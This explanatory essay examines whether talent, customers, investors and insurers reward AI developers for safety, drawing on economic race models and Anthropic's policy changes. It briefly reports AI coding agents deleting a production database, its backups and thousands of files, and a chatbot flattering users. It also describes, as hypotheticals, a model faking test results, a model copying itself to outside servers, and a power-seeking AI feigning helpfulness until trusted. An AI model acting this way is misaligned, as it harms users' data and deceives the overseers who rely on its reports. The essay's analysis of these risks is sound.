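# Talent, customers, investors and insurers as pressures for safety on AI developers

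## How markets could reward an AI developer for safety

Market pressure for safety is the influence that a company's workers, customers, investors and insurers have over how much care it takes. In artificial intelligence (AI), the companies that matter most are the frontier developers, which train models at or near the highest level of capability. They are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and a handful of others in the United States, China and Europe. Each decides how long to test a new model, which outsiders may examine it, how well to guard it against theft and when to hold back a launch. The law settles some of these matters, but much of the rest is up to the developer, and the people who supply its money and labour may be able to change what it decides.

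Researchers can turn down an AI developer's job offer or resign. Customers, from individuals with monthly subscriptions to governments buying access for thousands of staff, can refuse to buy. Investors and lenders can refuse to provide capital, and shareholders can also vote against directors. Insurers can refuse to cover losses the developer may cause or suffer. Outright refusal is the extreme case, and more often each group can demand better terms. Researchers can ask for a higher salary to join a firm they distrust, customers for a discount on a product that might misbehave, investors for a higher return on a risky investment, and insurers for a higher premium.

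### Safety practices and lagging developers

A safety practice is a costly step that lowers the chance or the size of harm. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), who all worked at OpenAI at the time, list four examples in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*: testing a system's safety and security during development, assessing its likely effects on society before release, being willing to delay the release, and being willing to abandon a project that fails a high bar. The definition is limited to costly steps because developers need no outside pressure to adopt safety work that pays for itself. For example, researchers first developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, as a safety technique, but it also makes models more helpful, as Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) point out in *Mapping Technical Safety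 Research at AI Companies*.

A lagging developer is a frontier or near-frontier developer whose safety practices fall short of those of its more careful rivals, whatever the ability of its models. Poor safety sometimes coincides with weak models, but FAR.AI (2026), in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap*, reported a hundredfold difference in the strength of safeguards among frontier models, which is hard to explain by differences in ability. When a company with a mediocre model and poor safety loses customers, nobody can tell which of the two drove them away. The harder and more important case is a company with poor safety whose model is good enough that people want it anyway.

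A developer that lags on safety can move up. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, grades developers in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI, the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral all failed, and the highest grade, Anthropic's, was only a C+.

### The adoption condition

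Take a developer that cares only about profit and is considering one safety practice. It will adopt the practice when

W + S + K + P > C + D

Each term is a sum of money, measured against what the developer could expect without the practice over the same period.

- W is wages saved. Researchers who prefer a careful employer may accept less pay or stay longer, which also saves the cost of replacing them.
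- S is the profit on sales gained. It includes new customers, higher prices, and the customers whom the developer would otherwise have lost after an accident.
- K is the saving from cheaper capital. On $10 billion of borrowing, an interest rate lower by a tenth of a percentage point is worth $10 million a year.
- P is the saving on insurance premiums. An insurer that expects to pay out less can charge less, though what it expects to pay depends on what the law would make the developer liable for.
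- C is the direct cost: staff, data, computing power, outside evaluators. Askell and colleagues also count lost performance (a self-driving car that must keep to a lower speed) and the revenue from lucrative products that a company declines to build.
- D is the cost of delay, meaning the profit lost by reaching the market later.

The evidence that a reputation for safety helps an AI developer attract talent and customers is thin. Delaney and colleagues write that it will "probably" help, and cite surveys in which majorities worry about AI and favour safety efforts. But people who hold these views may not change supplier because of them.

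On the right, D is likely to vary most. Askell and colleagues explain that the leader can patent its methods or keep them secret, retain customers who find it a nuisance to switch, and get scarce hardware, data and researchers before anyone else. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly warns that a company that delays a model for more testing may lose market share to less cautious competitors. But a follower can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and Askell and colleagues cite work arguing that these advantages often outweigh those of going first. Where they do, D is close to zero or negative.

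An invented example shows how much the closeness of a rival matters. Suppose a month of extra testing costs $20 million, and a rival is so close behind that the month's delay would cost another $150 million in profit. The four gains must then total more than $170 million to justify the testing. If the rival is a year behind and the delay would cost only $10 million, the same testing with the same customers requires gains of just over $30 million.

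The inequality leaves out conscience and the direct effect of law. A fine for skipping the practice would add another gain on the left. Founders, managers and staff also often care about what their products do to people, and Askell and colleagues say they don't find the profit-only company plausible. They use it as a kind of worst case, and they warn that treating companies as pure profit-seekers can help to make them so. The profit-only assumption is still the right starting point for asking whether outside pressure can change what an unwilling developer does.

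### Harm to customers and harm to everyone else

In April 2026 a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs code for a user, deleted the main database of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, the founder, Jeremy Crane, said a single command had wiped the database and its backups, and the outage lasted 30 hours. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists lost reservations and customer records among the damage. In September, *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported a similar incident in which Anthropic's own agent, Claude Code, had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds.

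This is product harm, which falls on the developer's own customers. They can respond by buying elsewhere or by warning other buyers, as Crane did in a long post on X.

Even here the developer feels only part of the loss. PocketOS was a customer of Cursor, and Cursor a customer of Anthropic, so a complaint has to travel up a chain of contracts. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, works out what such a chain does to incentives. In the model, one AI provider sells access to several competing firms, for instance travel agencies that use a chatbot. The chatbot saves each agency money but sometimes gives customers bad legal advice, and the agency's reputation suffers. An agency's cost per unit of output is

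c = a + b/n^β

where n is the effective amount of safety training data, a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is the penalty for imperfect training, and β sets how fast that penalty shrinks as data grows. The provider chooses its safety spending first. It then bargains with each agency over the access fee, after which the agencies can add safety training of their own and compete for business.

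The provider bears none of the accident costs, so it benefits from safety only through the fees it negotiates with the agencies. It negotiates these fees after it has already spent money on safety, and the agencies keep some of the gain. Tsoy finds that the provider may therefore invest less in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit, while the agencies generally invest more than that because they compete with each other. The result covers everyday errors such as toxic language and unqualified advice, but Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks.

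AI misuse can harm people who are not the developer's customers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, some of them in healthcare, and then extort them. A hospital in that position that had never bought anything from Anthropic would have no subscription to cancel. The customer was the criminal, and better safeguards would have made the product worse for that customer. Anthropic's 2026 report of the same title, which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes victims ranging from the targets of fake dating apps to dissidents under surveillance.

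Developers do act against harm to third parties. Anthropic, for example, banned the extortionist's accounts and built a new tool to detect similar activity. But victims who aren't customers can't put pressure on a developer by taking their business elsewhere, so the pressure has to come from another source. Economists call this a market failure, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that the incentive to invest in safety is even weaker when harm is spread thinly across many people, appears late or is hard to trace.

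Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, reaches a similar division from the economics of accidents. When an accident hurts customers, their willingness to pay already gives the firm a reason for care, and liability law has less left to do. When it hurts outsiders, as pollution does, the law carries much more of the weight. One of Trout's examples has no customer in it anywhere: a model still in testing copies itself to outside servers and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. (Trout deals only with accidents, so deliberate extortion lies outside the analysis.)

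In the inequality, third-party harm removes most of S, because customers don't protect themselves by leaving the developer, though some may still leave out of disapproval. W, K and P can remain, because researchers may refuse to work on something that endangers strangers, and investors and insurers may have to cover the damages. The reason for investors and insurers holds only if a court would make the developer pay, and only up to what the developer owns. Beyond that point, the developer is "judgment-proof".

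### Being safe and looking safe

All of these rewards depend on somebody being able to tell a careful developer from a careless one. Suppose two developers offer equally capable models, and one has spent $100 million on testing. If buyers cannot tell which, they will pay both the same, and the careful developer will be $100 million worse off.

Askell and colleagues compare the buyer of an AI system to someone trying to judge aviation software. Customers can wait to see which products fail, which works tolerably well for small, frequent failures but poorly for irreversible ones. The developer may not know how safe its system is either, since neural networks are hard to interpret and their failures hard to predict. Trout, reviewing the theoretical literature, reports that the less buyers can see of a product's safety, the further the maker's care tends to fall below the efficient level. A firm's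 reputation can partly close this gap, but less so as competition increases. Insurers may also help, because they can inspect a developer before covering it and stand to lose money if they misjudge the risk.

Public rankings are another attempt at a remedy. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies in six areas so that outsiders can compare them, with the stated aim of creating reputational pressure. However, eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the grades combine technical risk assessment with matters such as governance and transparency, and do not certify how safely any particular model behaves in use.

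A developer can look safer than it is, because the gains in the inequality depend on what outsiders believe, while the costs depend on what the developer does. A reluctant developer will therefore favour inexpensive, visible measures such as published promises. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the index's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. Any goodwill those commitments earned came before the developers had to keep them. A developer can also be safer than it looks, because it cannot display some of its practices. It can hardly publish the details of how it protects a model from thieves, so outsiders have little basis for rewarding good protection over bad.

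Published research also hints that companies favour safety work their users will notice. Delaney and colleagues counted 80 papers on safe development from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. Thirty-one were about improving human feedback, a field whose current methods help to stop chatbots from offending users and so protect the company's reputation. One was about deliberately building small deceptive models to test remedies, and none was about the risks of many AI systems interacting. This evidence is weak because nineteen papers were about mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to understand a model's internal workings, which few users would notice, and because the count leaves out research the companies didn't publish.

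### Three views

One view is that market rewards for safety are effective, because a developer that sells well while being visibly careful forces its rivals to copy it, which Anthropic has popularised as a "race to the top". Another is that competition overwhelms these rewards, because a developer loses more by releasing its products late than it gains from a good reputation. A third is that market rewards are effective only when law backs them, for example by making developers pay for harm to third parties, disclose what they do or carry insurance.

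Much of the disagreement is about the size of the terms in the inequality. People disagree about how much researchers, customers, investors and insurers pay for safety compared with what a month's delay costs, and about how much of the harm falls on people who have no contract with the developer to cancel. They also disagree about whether outsiders can tell a careful developer from one that only appears careful, and whether a developer that lags on safety can escape the pressure by selling to buyers and hiring staff who don't ask about it.

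## The view that safety wins talent, customers and capital

Anthropic's founders hold this view most openly. To justify starting a company that sells AI, they had to explain why one careful seller would make the others more careful. Several of them had worked on safety at OpenAI and left to build a competitor, even though they worried about where AI was heading. In *Building Anthropic*, a recorded conversation among the company's co-founders, one of them recalls doubting that the world needed another AI company and arguing for a long time for a nonprofit that would do only safety research. Others mention how much capital frontier work requires.

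Anthropic's founders describe the "race to the top" as a bet. One co-founder says that "markets are pragmatic", so the better Anthropic does, the more reason rivals have to copy whatever made it succeed, and that they will copy its safety work if that is part of the reason. Anthropic would develop safety measures and let anyone use them. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, adds that a company which stays competitive while operating safely exerts a great "gravitational pull" on the industry. The forces he lists are regulation, where people want to work and, "even sometimes, the views of customers".

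Customers come last in that list, and the claim about them is hedged, but Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, treats them as central. "No one says, 'We want a less safe product,'" she says in *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI*. She compares publishing a model's limits and jailbreaks (prompts that get round its safeguards) to a carmaker releasing crash-test results, and says that Anthropic is in effect setting minimum safety standards through what it sells.

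Dario Amodei's usual example of a race to the top is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, which tied stronger safeguards to specific abilities in the company's models. Fortune (2025) reports that Amodei presents the policy, the first of its kind, as an example for others to follow, and contrasts the race to the top with a "race to the bottom" in which companies release products as fast as they can. According to AiNews, when Anthropic published a third version in February 2026, it said that one of the policy's purposes was to encourage a race to the top.

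Holden Karnofsky, who advises Anthropic on risks from advanced AI and is married to Daniela Amodei, describes three ways one company can improve safety across the industry in *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, a 2025 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours. It can make a safety practice easier to adopt, which leaves rivals less excuse for skipping it. It can also win recruits by being responsible, so that rivals have to compete on responsibility and may develop practices of their own. Or it can publish what it learns about its models, which helps regardless of what rivals do and doesn't depend on market pressure. In terms of the adoption condition, the first lowers a rival's C and the second raises its W.

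### What has to be true

The argument depends on five claims.

1. Some customers and researchers care about safety enough to act on it. The co-founders say they often hear on customer calls, "We're going with Claude because we know it's safer." Dario Amodei says that many employees turned down lucrative offers from Meta, as The Decoder reports. In both cases a company is describing its own appeal.

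2. They can tell which developer is careful. Karnofsky thinks anyone can do this by reading the news. But Karnofsky's method is to weigh some twenty things a company has done against its competitors' record, and he warns against relying on any single pledge or governance mechanism. A researcher choosing an employer might go to that trouble. A firm shopping for a customer-service chatbot probably won't.

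3. A careful developer can stay at the frontier. One co-founder argues that a company which nobly fails leaves the decisions to people who don't care. Karnofsky had doubted that anyone could do both, and says that Anthropic has managed it so far because good researchers come for the safety work and their talent gives the company slack to pay for it. He also calls it "a very strong possibility" that fiercer competition will use up the slack. Anthropic has paid for caution at least once: Dario Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* that it held back the first version of Claude for about six months, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, so as not to start a race. The race started anyway, and Anthropic caught up.

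4. Rivals lose enough business or staff to copy the practice. The co-founders point out that within months of Anthropic's policy the three most prominent AI companies all had one. The timing fits, but so do other explanations. By the co-founders' own account, Anthropic left the design to Paul Christiano, a researcher outside the company, because rivals were less likely to adopt a scheme that came from a competitor. Karnofsky, who worked on it too, recalls that AI companies already wanted to be seen as responsible. Neither account mentions a rival that lost a customer or a researcher.

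5. What rivals copy is the substance. A seat belt works in anybody's car, but a policy document does nothing unless the company follows it. Karnofsky says the original template for these policies had an escape clause: a company that couldn't meet its own standard could carry on if competitors were going ahead with equally capable and equally unprotected models, so long as it was open about it. Many readers took the policies for promises to stop. Companies can also copy a retreat. In GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation hopes that other developers will adopt the risk reports introduced in the 2026 version, but worries that they will treat the update as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

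If all five hold, the leader's advantage disappears as rivals catch up. Once every developer has adopted the same safety practice, it no longer attracts anyone, though a developer without it may still drive people away. The leader then needs another practice to stand out, which is presumably why the founders call it a race.

### Reputation as something to lose

Economists had a theory of this kind long before AI companies existed. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked whether a firm would keep its promises about quality if no court enforced them and its managers placed no value on honesty. In their model, a firm can make a good product or a poor one, and buyers can't tell which it is until they use it. They then tell every other buyer at no cost. Nobody buys again from a firm that cheated, and the firm can't reopen under another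 name.

Klein and Leffler show that the threat of losing all future sales isn't enough to make a firm maintain quality if competition has pushed the price down to the cost of making the good product. Future sales would then earn no profit, so the firm gives up nothing by losing them, but it can profit by selling one batch of the poor product at the good product's price. Buyers expect this and refuse to pay for quality they can't check, so nobody supplies it.

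What keeps the firm honest is a price premium. Let H be the profit per period from honest production at the higher price, F the profit from a single period of cheating, and r the interest rate per period. Honest production earns H in every period, which is worth H/r today. Cheating earns F once, worth F/(1 + r). The firm stays honest when

H/r > F/(1 + r), which is the same as F/H < (1 + r)/r

At an interest rate of 5%, the right-hand side of the second form is 21, so a firm that earns $10 million a year honestly will cheat only if a year of cheating would bring in more than $210 million. If its managers think the next few years will decide the whole market, and discount later profits at 50% a year, the right-hand side falls to 3 and the firm will cheat for anything over $30 million. People who believe they are in a race to build transformative AI may well think this way, in which case concern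 for their reputation restrains them much less than it would restrain a maker of washing machines.

For this purpose, the price has to be far enough above the costs a firm could recover by closing down, not above all its costs. Money spent on training a model is gone whether or not customers stay, so a developer can lose money overall and still have profitable sales to protect. But AI developers have had many first-time customers, and Klein and Leffler note that the gains from cheating grow when new, uninformed buyers keep arriving or old ones forget, so the premium has to be larger.

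How well AI products meet the model's conditions depends on the kind of failure.

| Condition | Everyday failures | Rare or hidden dangers |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers purchase repeatedly | Yes, through subscriptions and pay-per-use access | Yes, but years of sales may come before the first accident |
| Buyers discover poor quality after purchase | Usually, as when a coding agent deletes files | Seldom, because a model that thieves could easily steal works as well as a guarded one |
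| Buyers tell one another | Largely, through social media and reviews | Only if someone traces the harm to the model |
| Buyers know who made the product | Partly, since many apps run on another company's model | Partly, and investigators may blame the human user |
| The firm earns a premium it would lose | Probably, for the best models | Probably, but the harm may be far larger than the premium |

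Karnofsky notes that many customers use AI under agreements that the developer will keep no record of what they do with it. If a model caused a disaster in such a setting, people might never trace it to AI, and then the developer's reputation would not suffer. Customers ask for these agreements for legitimate privacy and business reasons, but their demands make a dangerous failure harder to detect.

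### Letting buyers see more

If buyers can't observe safety, somebody could measure it for them. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, start from companies that would like to use AI and hold back because they can't judge its risks. On this account safety helps to sell AI, since it removes a reason for not buying. They write the risk-adjusted value (RAV) of an AI investment as

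RAV = E(X) − λσ(X)

where E(X) is the expected return, σ(X) is the standard deviation (how widely the possible returns spread around that figure) and λ is how strongly the buyer dislikes uncertainty. Take an invented project with an expected return of $10 million, a spread of $4 million and a λ of 0.5. It is worth $8 million to the buyer. A safer supplier who halves the spread raises that to $9 million, so the buyer could pay up to $1 million more for the safer product. In a period of hype, Tomei and colleagues observe, λ is low. At 0.1, the same improvement is worth only $200,000. Harm to outsiders doesn't count in E(X) at all unless somebody adds it explicitly.

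They describe four tools that could reward companies financially for lowering risk. Insurers can charge careful companies less. Auditors can check a developer's claims, including ones that depend on trade secrets it can't publish. Large buyers can make safety standards a condition of contracts, as the US military, with its annual budget of $916 billion, does for its suppliers. Investors can examine a company's risks before they invest.

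All of these people need comparable information, so the paper's main proposal is standardised disclosure. Each quarter, a developer would report how much it spent on computing power for safety work and for each stage of training. It would also describe how it wants its models to behave and how it trains them to do so, and report the scale, frequency and results of adversarial tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model fail. The list also includes data-centre energy use, which is a poor indicator of whether a model is dangerous. Developers with lower risk would then raise capital on better terms and win more contracts, and competitors would follow their example. The paper calls this a "virtuous cycle". The mechanism is much the same as Anthropic's, but with more people applying pressure.

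Tomei and colleagues' historical cases support the idea unevenly. When Zoom's video calls turned out to have weak encryption, the company brought in outside security firms and then introduced end-to-end encryption. That is a fair example of a company improving security to protect its reputation, but the people at risk were Zoom's own users. BP lost $105 billion in market value after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, and they credit investors with forcing it to disclose more and manage risk better. But BP also paid $65 billion in clean-up costs and legal settlements, so its investors were reacting largely to the law, and they did so after the spill had happened.

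Tomei and colleagues don't claim that markets alone can protect the public. They also worry about "safety washing", in which companies report whatever makes them look good. Inconsistent measures have let funds that promise to invest ethically do this, and common standards are supposed to prevent it in AI. Standards would only help buyers compare the things the standards cover. Companies can easily report their spending on safety computation, but that measures effort, and there is no agreed measure of how likely a model is to do something catastrophic.

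### Is safety the same thing as a good product?

Supporters of this view have an argument that avoids much of the measurement problem. The co-founders say customers want helpful and harmless models, not ones that make things up or that strangers can easily jailbreak. If reliability and alignment (a model doing what people intend) partly overlap, customers pay for alignment whenever they pay for reliability, even if they don't care about catastrophe or know the word "alignment".

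Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the standard example. The co-founders say they scaled up language models because earlier ones weren't smart enough for the technique to work. The technique later spread across the industry, as did Anthropic's method of training a model on written principles. But Karnofsky, who does not take a side, reports that some people argue the popularity of these methods shows they were commercial improvements and not really about safety.

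A method can make an AI system both safer and more commercially useful and still leave the worst risks alone, because customers pay for the behaviour they notice. Karnofsky himself describes how an AI system that wanted to take power might do best by being as helpful, harmless and honest as it could until people had put it in charge of nearly everything. Customers would be very happy with such a system. They also don't see more ordinary problems in daily use, such as weak protection against the theft of a model.

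One reply is that visible and hidden faults can have the same cause. Karnofsky expects some useful remedies to be fairly boring, such as finding and removing cases in a model's training where it was accidentally rewarded for cheating, lying or seeking power. A customer whose coding agent fakes its test results would happily pay for that. But the customer would be paying to remove the cheating it catches, and it would take testing to learn whether the remedy also removes hidden faults, since sales figures wouldn't show this.

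Karnofsky also argues that customers needn't pay much for the hidden part of safety if somebody makes it cheap. He compares this to solar power, which became competitive after heavy spending on research. His examples include filters that make jailbreaking much harder and limits on how fast data can leave a company's servers, which slow down anyone trying to steal a model. This seems right for practices that are expensive mainly to invent. It hardly applies to a long delay or an abandoned product, where the cost is lost revenue that engineering can't remove.

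In Karnofsky's account, staff do the most to support safety work that customers can't see. He says many of Anthropic's best people are there because they want the company to accept the sacrifices that safety requires. Researchers can judge the quality of a safety test or security measure in a way that chatbot subscribers can't, and they can quit if it is poor. But they see only their own employer's practices from the inside, and have to judge other developers largely by reputation.

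## The view that competition punishes safety spending

In April 2025 an update made ChatGPT flatter its users heavily. After customers complained, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it "too sycophantic and annoying" and promised some fixes the same day. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, had called the race toward artificial general intelligence (AGI) a "very risky gamble", as Nolan reported in *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (2025). "Don't rely on a 'race to the top'", which Adler (2025) published in the newsletter *Clear-Eyed AI* that April, accepts that competition can improve safety in cases like ChatGPT's flattery, because customers get upset when a model is unreliable, and once one developer finds a remedy its rivals have to find one too.

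Adler objects that pressure to be safer doesn't ensure that every developer acts safely. Suppose nine out of ten developers fix a fault in their models. If the fault is that the models flatter users, the nine developers' users are better off, and the tenth developer harms mainly its own customers. If the fault is that the models help people build biological weapons, people who want one will go to the tenth developer, and the other nine will have achieved much less. The "adoption problem" is Adler's term for the problem of getting every relevant developer to adopt safe enough practices.

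The post's main evidence is that Meta published a safety framework 17 months after Anthropic did, an example Anthropic itself likes to use. GovAI counts eleven companies that have followed Anthropic with similar frameworks, so adoption is happening, but 17 months is a long time in this industry. In May 2025 Adler warned that AI able to help build bioweapons could soon be available from many developers, and safeguards adopted after that ability has spread would be too late.

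Even the flattery case is less encouraging than it looks, because customers who noticed the problem had no easy way to tell whether it was gone. Adler tested ChatGPT again in May, after the promised fixes, and described the results as "extremely weird".

The argument so far is that customers don't press developers to reduce some dangers. Economists who model the race to AGI go further and conclude that a developer that spends on reducing those dangers loses ground to rivals that don't.

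### Dividing resources between speed and safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models several firms racing to build AGI, meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides limited resources between safety and speed, which raises its chance of building AGI first. Putting more into safety slows the firm down but lowers the chance of "doom", a catastrophe that hits every firm no matter which one causes it.

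Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that splitting the same industry resources among more firms raises both total speed and the risk of doom once AGI arrives. A simplified contest shows why. Let a firm's chance of winning be its share of the industry's total speed:

chance of winning = s / (s + s′)

where s is the firm's own speed and s′ is the combined speed of its rivals. With N equal firms, a firm that goes 1% faster raises its chance of winning by about (1 − 1/N)%. That is half a percent with two firms and nine tenths of a percent with ten. The benefit of making its own AGI safer, should it win, doesn't grow with the number of rivals in the same way, so the balance tips toward speed. The firms are also smaller. A winner that holds a tenth of the industry's resources has less to spend on safety than one that holds half.

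According to the paper, achieving AGI has a positive expected value for the firm that does it only if the market is below a critical size. Above that size the expected value is negative, but firms race anyway.

Suppose, for illustration, that a firm values winning safely at 100 and counts doom as a loss of 300. With a few firms in the race, the chance of doom is 20%, so winning is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20. As more firms enter, each cuts its safety spending, and the chance rises to 30%. Winning is now worth 70 − 90 = −20, so the firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, but it can't choose that outcome. If a rival wins at the same level of risk, the firm gets no prize and still faces the expected loss of 90. Winning is 70 better than losing to a rival, so the firm keeps racing. The critical market size here is the number of firms at which the risk reaches 25% and winning is worth zero.

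In an interview with the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Wioletta Dziuda says that firms in this position "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". The Harris School says this explains why some AI leaders warn about their own technology while spending billions on it. For example, just after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the company's Jakub Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

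### How much rests on the assumptions

The most important assumption is that being first is worth an enormous amount. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates the effect of this prize from the effect of each firm bearing only part of the danger it creates. In Gan's calibration, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff, they would take 69 months. When full-speed development carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, removing the prize for being first eliminates over 90% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule. When the chance is 25%, it eliminates 69%. These figures assume the prize is removed before the other effect; averaged over both orders, the prize accounts for 65% and 44% of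 the difference. If followers can do nearly as well as leaders, as some work on first-mover advantage suggests, much of the reason to race disappears.

The claim that each extra firm makes things worse is less well supported. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), which presents an earlier model, finds the opposite. In that model, players push a dangerous activity toward an unknown threshold that would destroy them all. The danger arises once there are two competitors, but additional ones reduce recklessness. Polborn also co-wrote the AGI paper, so the difference comes from the models' set-ups and not from rival schools of economists. Gan finds that if each lab adds a fixed hazard, labs may devote less to research as more of them join, though total risk still rises in the cases Gan calibrates. In all three models, competition adds danger, but the models differ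 on the effect of adding more competitors.

Timing matters too. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, point out that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues have firms choose once and for all. In Fudenberg and Koh's own model two firms watch each other and can change speed at any moment, while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. A firm that is ahead can race to a chosen distance beyond what is safe, then pause until safety or its rival catches up. Which outcome is stable depends on how dangerous it is to run ahead:

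- If the danger is low, only racing is an equilibrium (a pattern that neither firm gains by departing from alone).
- If it is intermediate, both racing and pacing are equilibria, so two firms in identical circumstances could end up doing either.
- If it is high, pacing survives as an equilibrium and racing doesn't.

Purely selfish firms can restrain themselves if they are frightened enough, even without pressure from customers or regulators. This restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide what they have built, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

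*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a bleaker model, in which a catastrophe does every player the same harm whether a firm waits or deploys, so its size doesn't affect the decision. This seems too strong for an industry with a handful of leading firms, because a leader that pauses can lower its own risk. That is why the size of the danger matters so much to the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Competition can even make firms wait too long. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that firms may delay deployment to learn from a rival's experiments at the rival's expense, although a first-mover advantage can instead push them to deploy too early.

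### Adding customers and staff to the race

These models include almost no market pressure for safety, so they can't show that such pressure fails. In Gan's model, labs serve customers with whatever computing power is left after research and safety, but those services add nothing to the final payoff. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms divide resources between speed and safety, and no buyer pays extra for safety.

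Suppose customers and staff did reward safety. In the simplified contest with three equal firms, a firm that gives up 1% of its speed loses about 0.22 percentage points of its chance of winning. If the prize is $50 billion, the firm loses about $110 million in expectation, which a large developer could plausibly recover through better sales and easier hiring. If the prize is $1 trillion, the same slowdown costs $2.2 billion. This cost of delay is the D in the adoption condition, and in a race for AGI it may far exceed anything chatbot buyers would pay. The effect of market pressure therefore depends heavily on how big developers believe the prize to be.

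A customer who pays more for a careful firm's product gives that firm money it can spend on speed rather than safety. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that greater resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, and that they reduce the risk of doom when the market is below the critical size but increase it when the market is above that size. Their result concerns resources for all firms, so it doesn't show what happens when only the careful one gets more.

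Staff could change the model more deeply, because talent also makes a firm faster. If a careful firm attracts enough good researchers to make up for the resources it puts into safety, safety no longer slows it down, and a careless rival has to copy it to keep up. This is the Anthropic founders' bet in the model's terms. It works only if researchers strongly prefer careful firms and the rival can't outbid the careful firm for them.

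More safety spending may also be a poor substitute for going slower. In Gan's model, labs start by devoting 5% of their computing power to safety research. Requiring all of them to raise this to 25% lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 53.6%, whereas the slower common pace lowers it to 4.1%. Customers might reward a developer for having a large safety team, but they seem less likely to reward it for releasing its next model years later.

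Gan's numbers deserve only limited weight. The 75% comes from a worked scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan uses it as an illustration. The weak effect of safety spending also follows partly from the model's assumption that quadrupling the computing power for safety research speeds up learning by only 50%. But the objection doesn't depend on the exact figures. Gan applies it to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed, so each lab still gains as much by going faster.

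One finding partly supports the idea of a race to the top. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues report that if a firm can convincingly commit to moving more carefully, its rivals should slow down too, because they have less to fear from it. Gan also finds that a believable commitment slows rivals, but only partly, and the industry gets only part of the benefit of a common rule.

### Anthropic withdraws its commitment to pause

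For two and a half years the AI industry had something close to such a commitment. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, stated that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safeguards fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable.

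Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from 24 February 2026, dropped that language. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the measures on the second list that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

| | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
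| Safeguards fall short | Anthropic will not train or deploy the model | Anthropic publishes a risk report with its reasons for continuing or not |
| AI that dramatically speeds up AI research | At minimum, security against theft by state-level attackers | Ambitious security research and close monitoring of internal AI work; security against states becomes a recommendation to the industry |
| Competitors' conduct | Anthropic may lower its safeguards if a rival reaches the same abilities without equivalent ones | Anthropic follows the industry recommendations when confident that rivals do, and tries to match a rival's better safeguards at similar cost |

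The old policy had an escape clause in a footnote, which GovAI found had widened between versions. The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second required only that a competitor be about to cross the same threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic started with strong safeguards that it could relax under the old policy, whereas it now starts with weaker safeguards and adds stronger ones if others do so or if it has a clear lead.

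Anthropic's stated reason resembles the reasoning in the models above. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". But Anthropic adds that the situation "has not yet arisen", so it acted on competition it expected, before any pause had made it fall behind.

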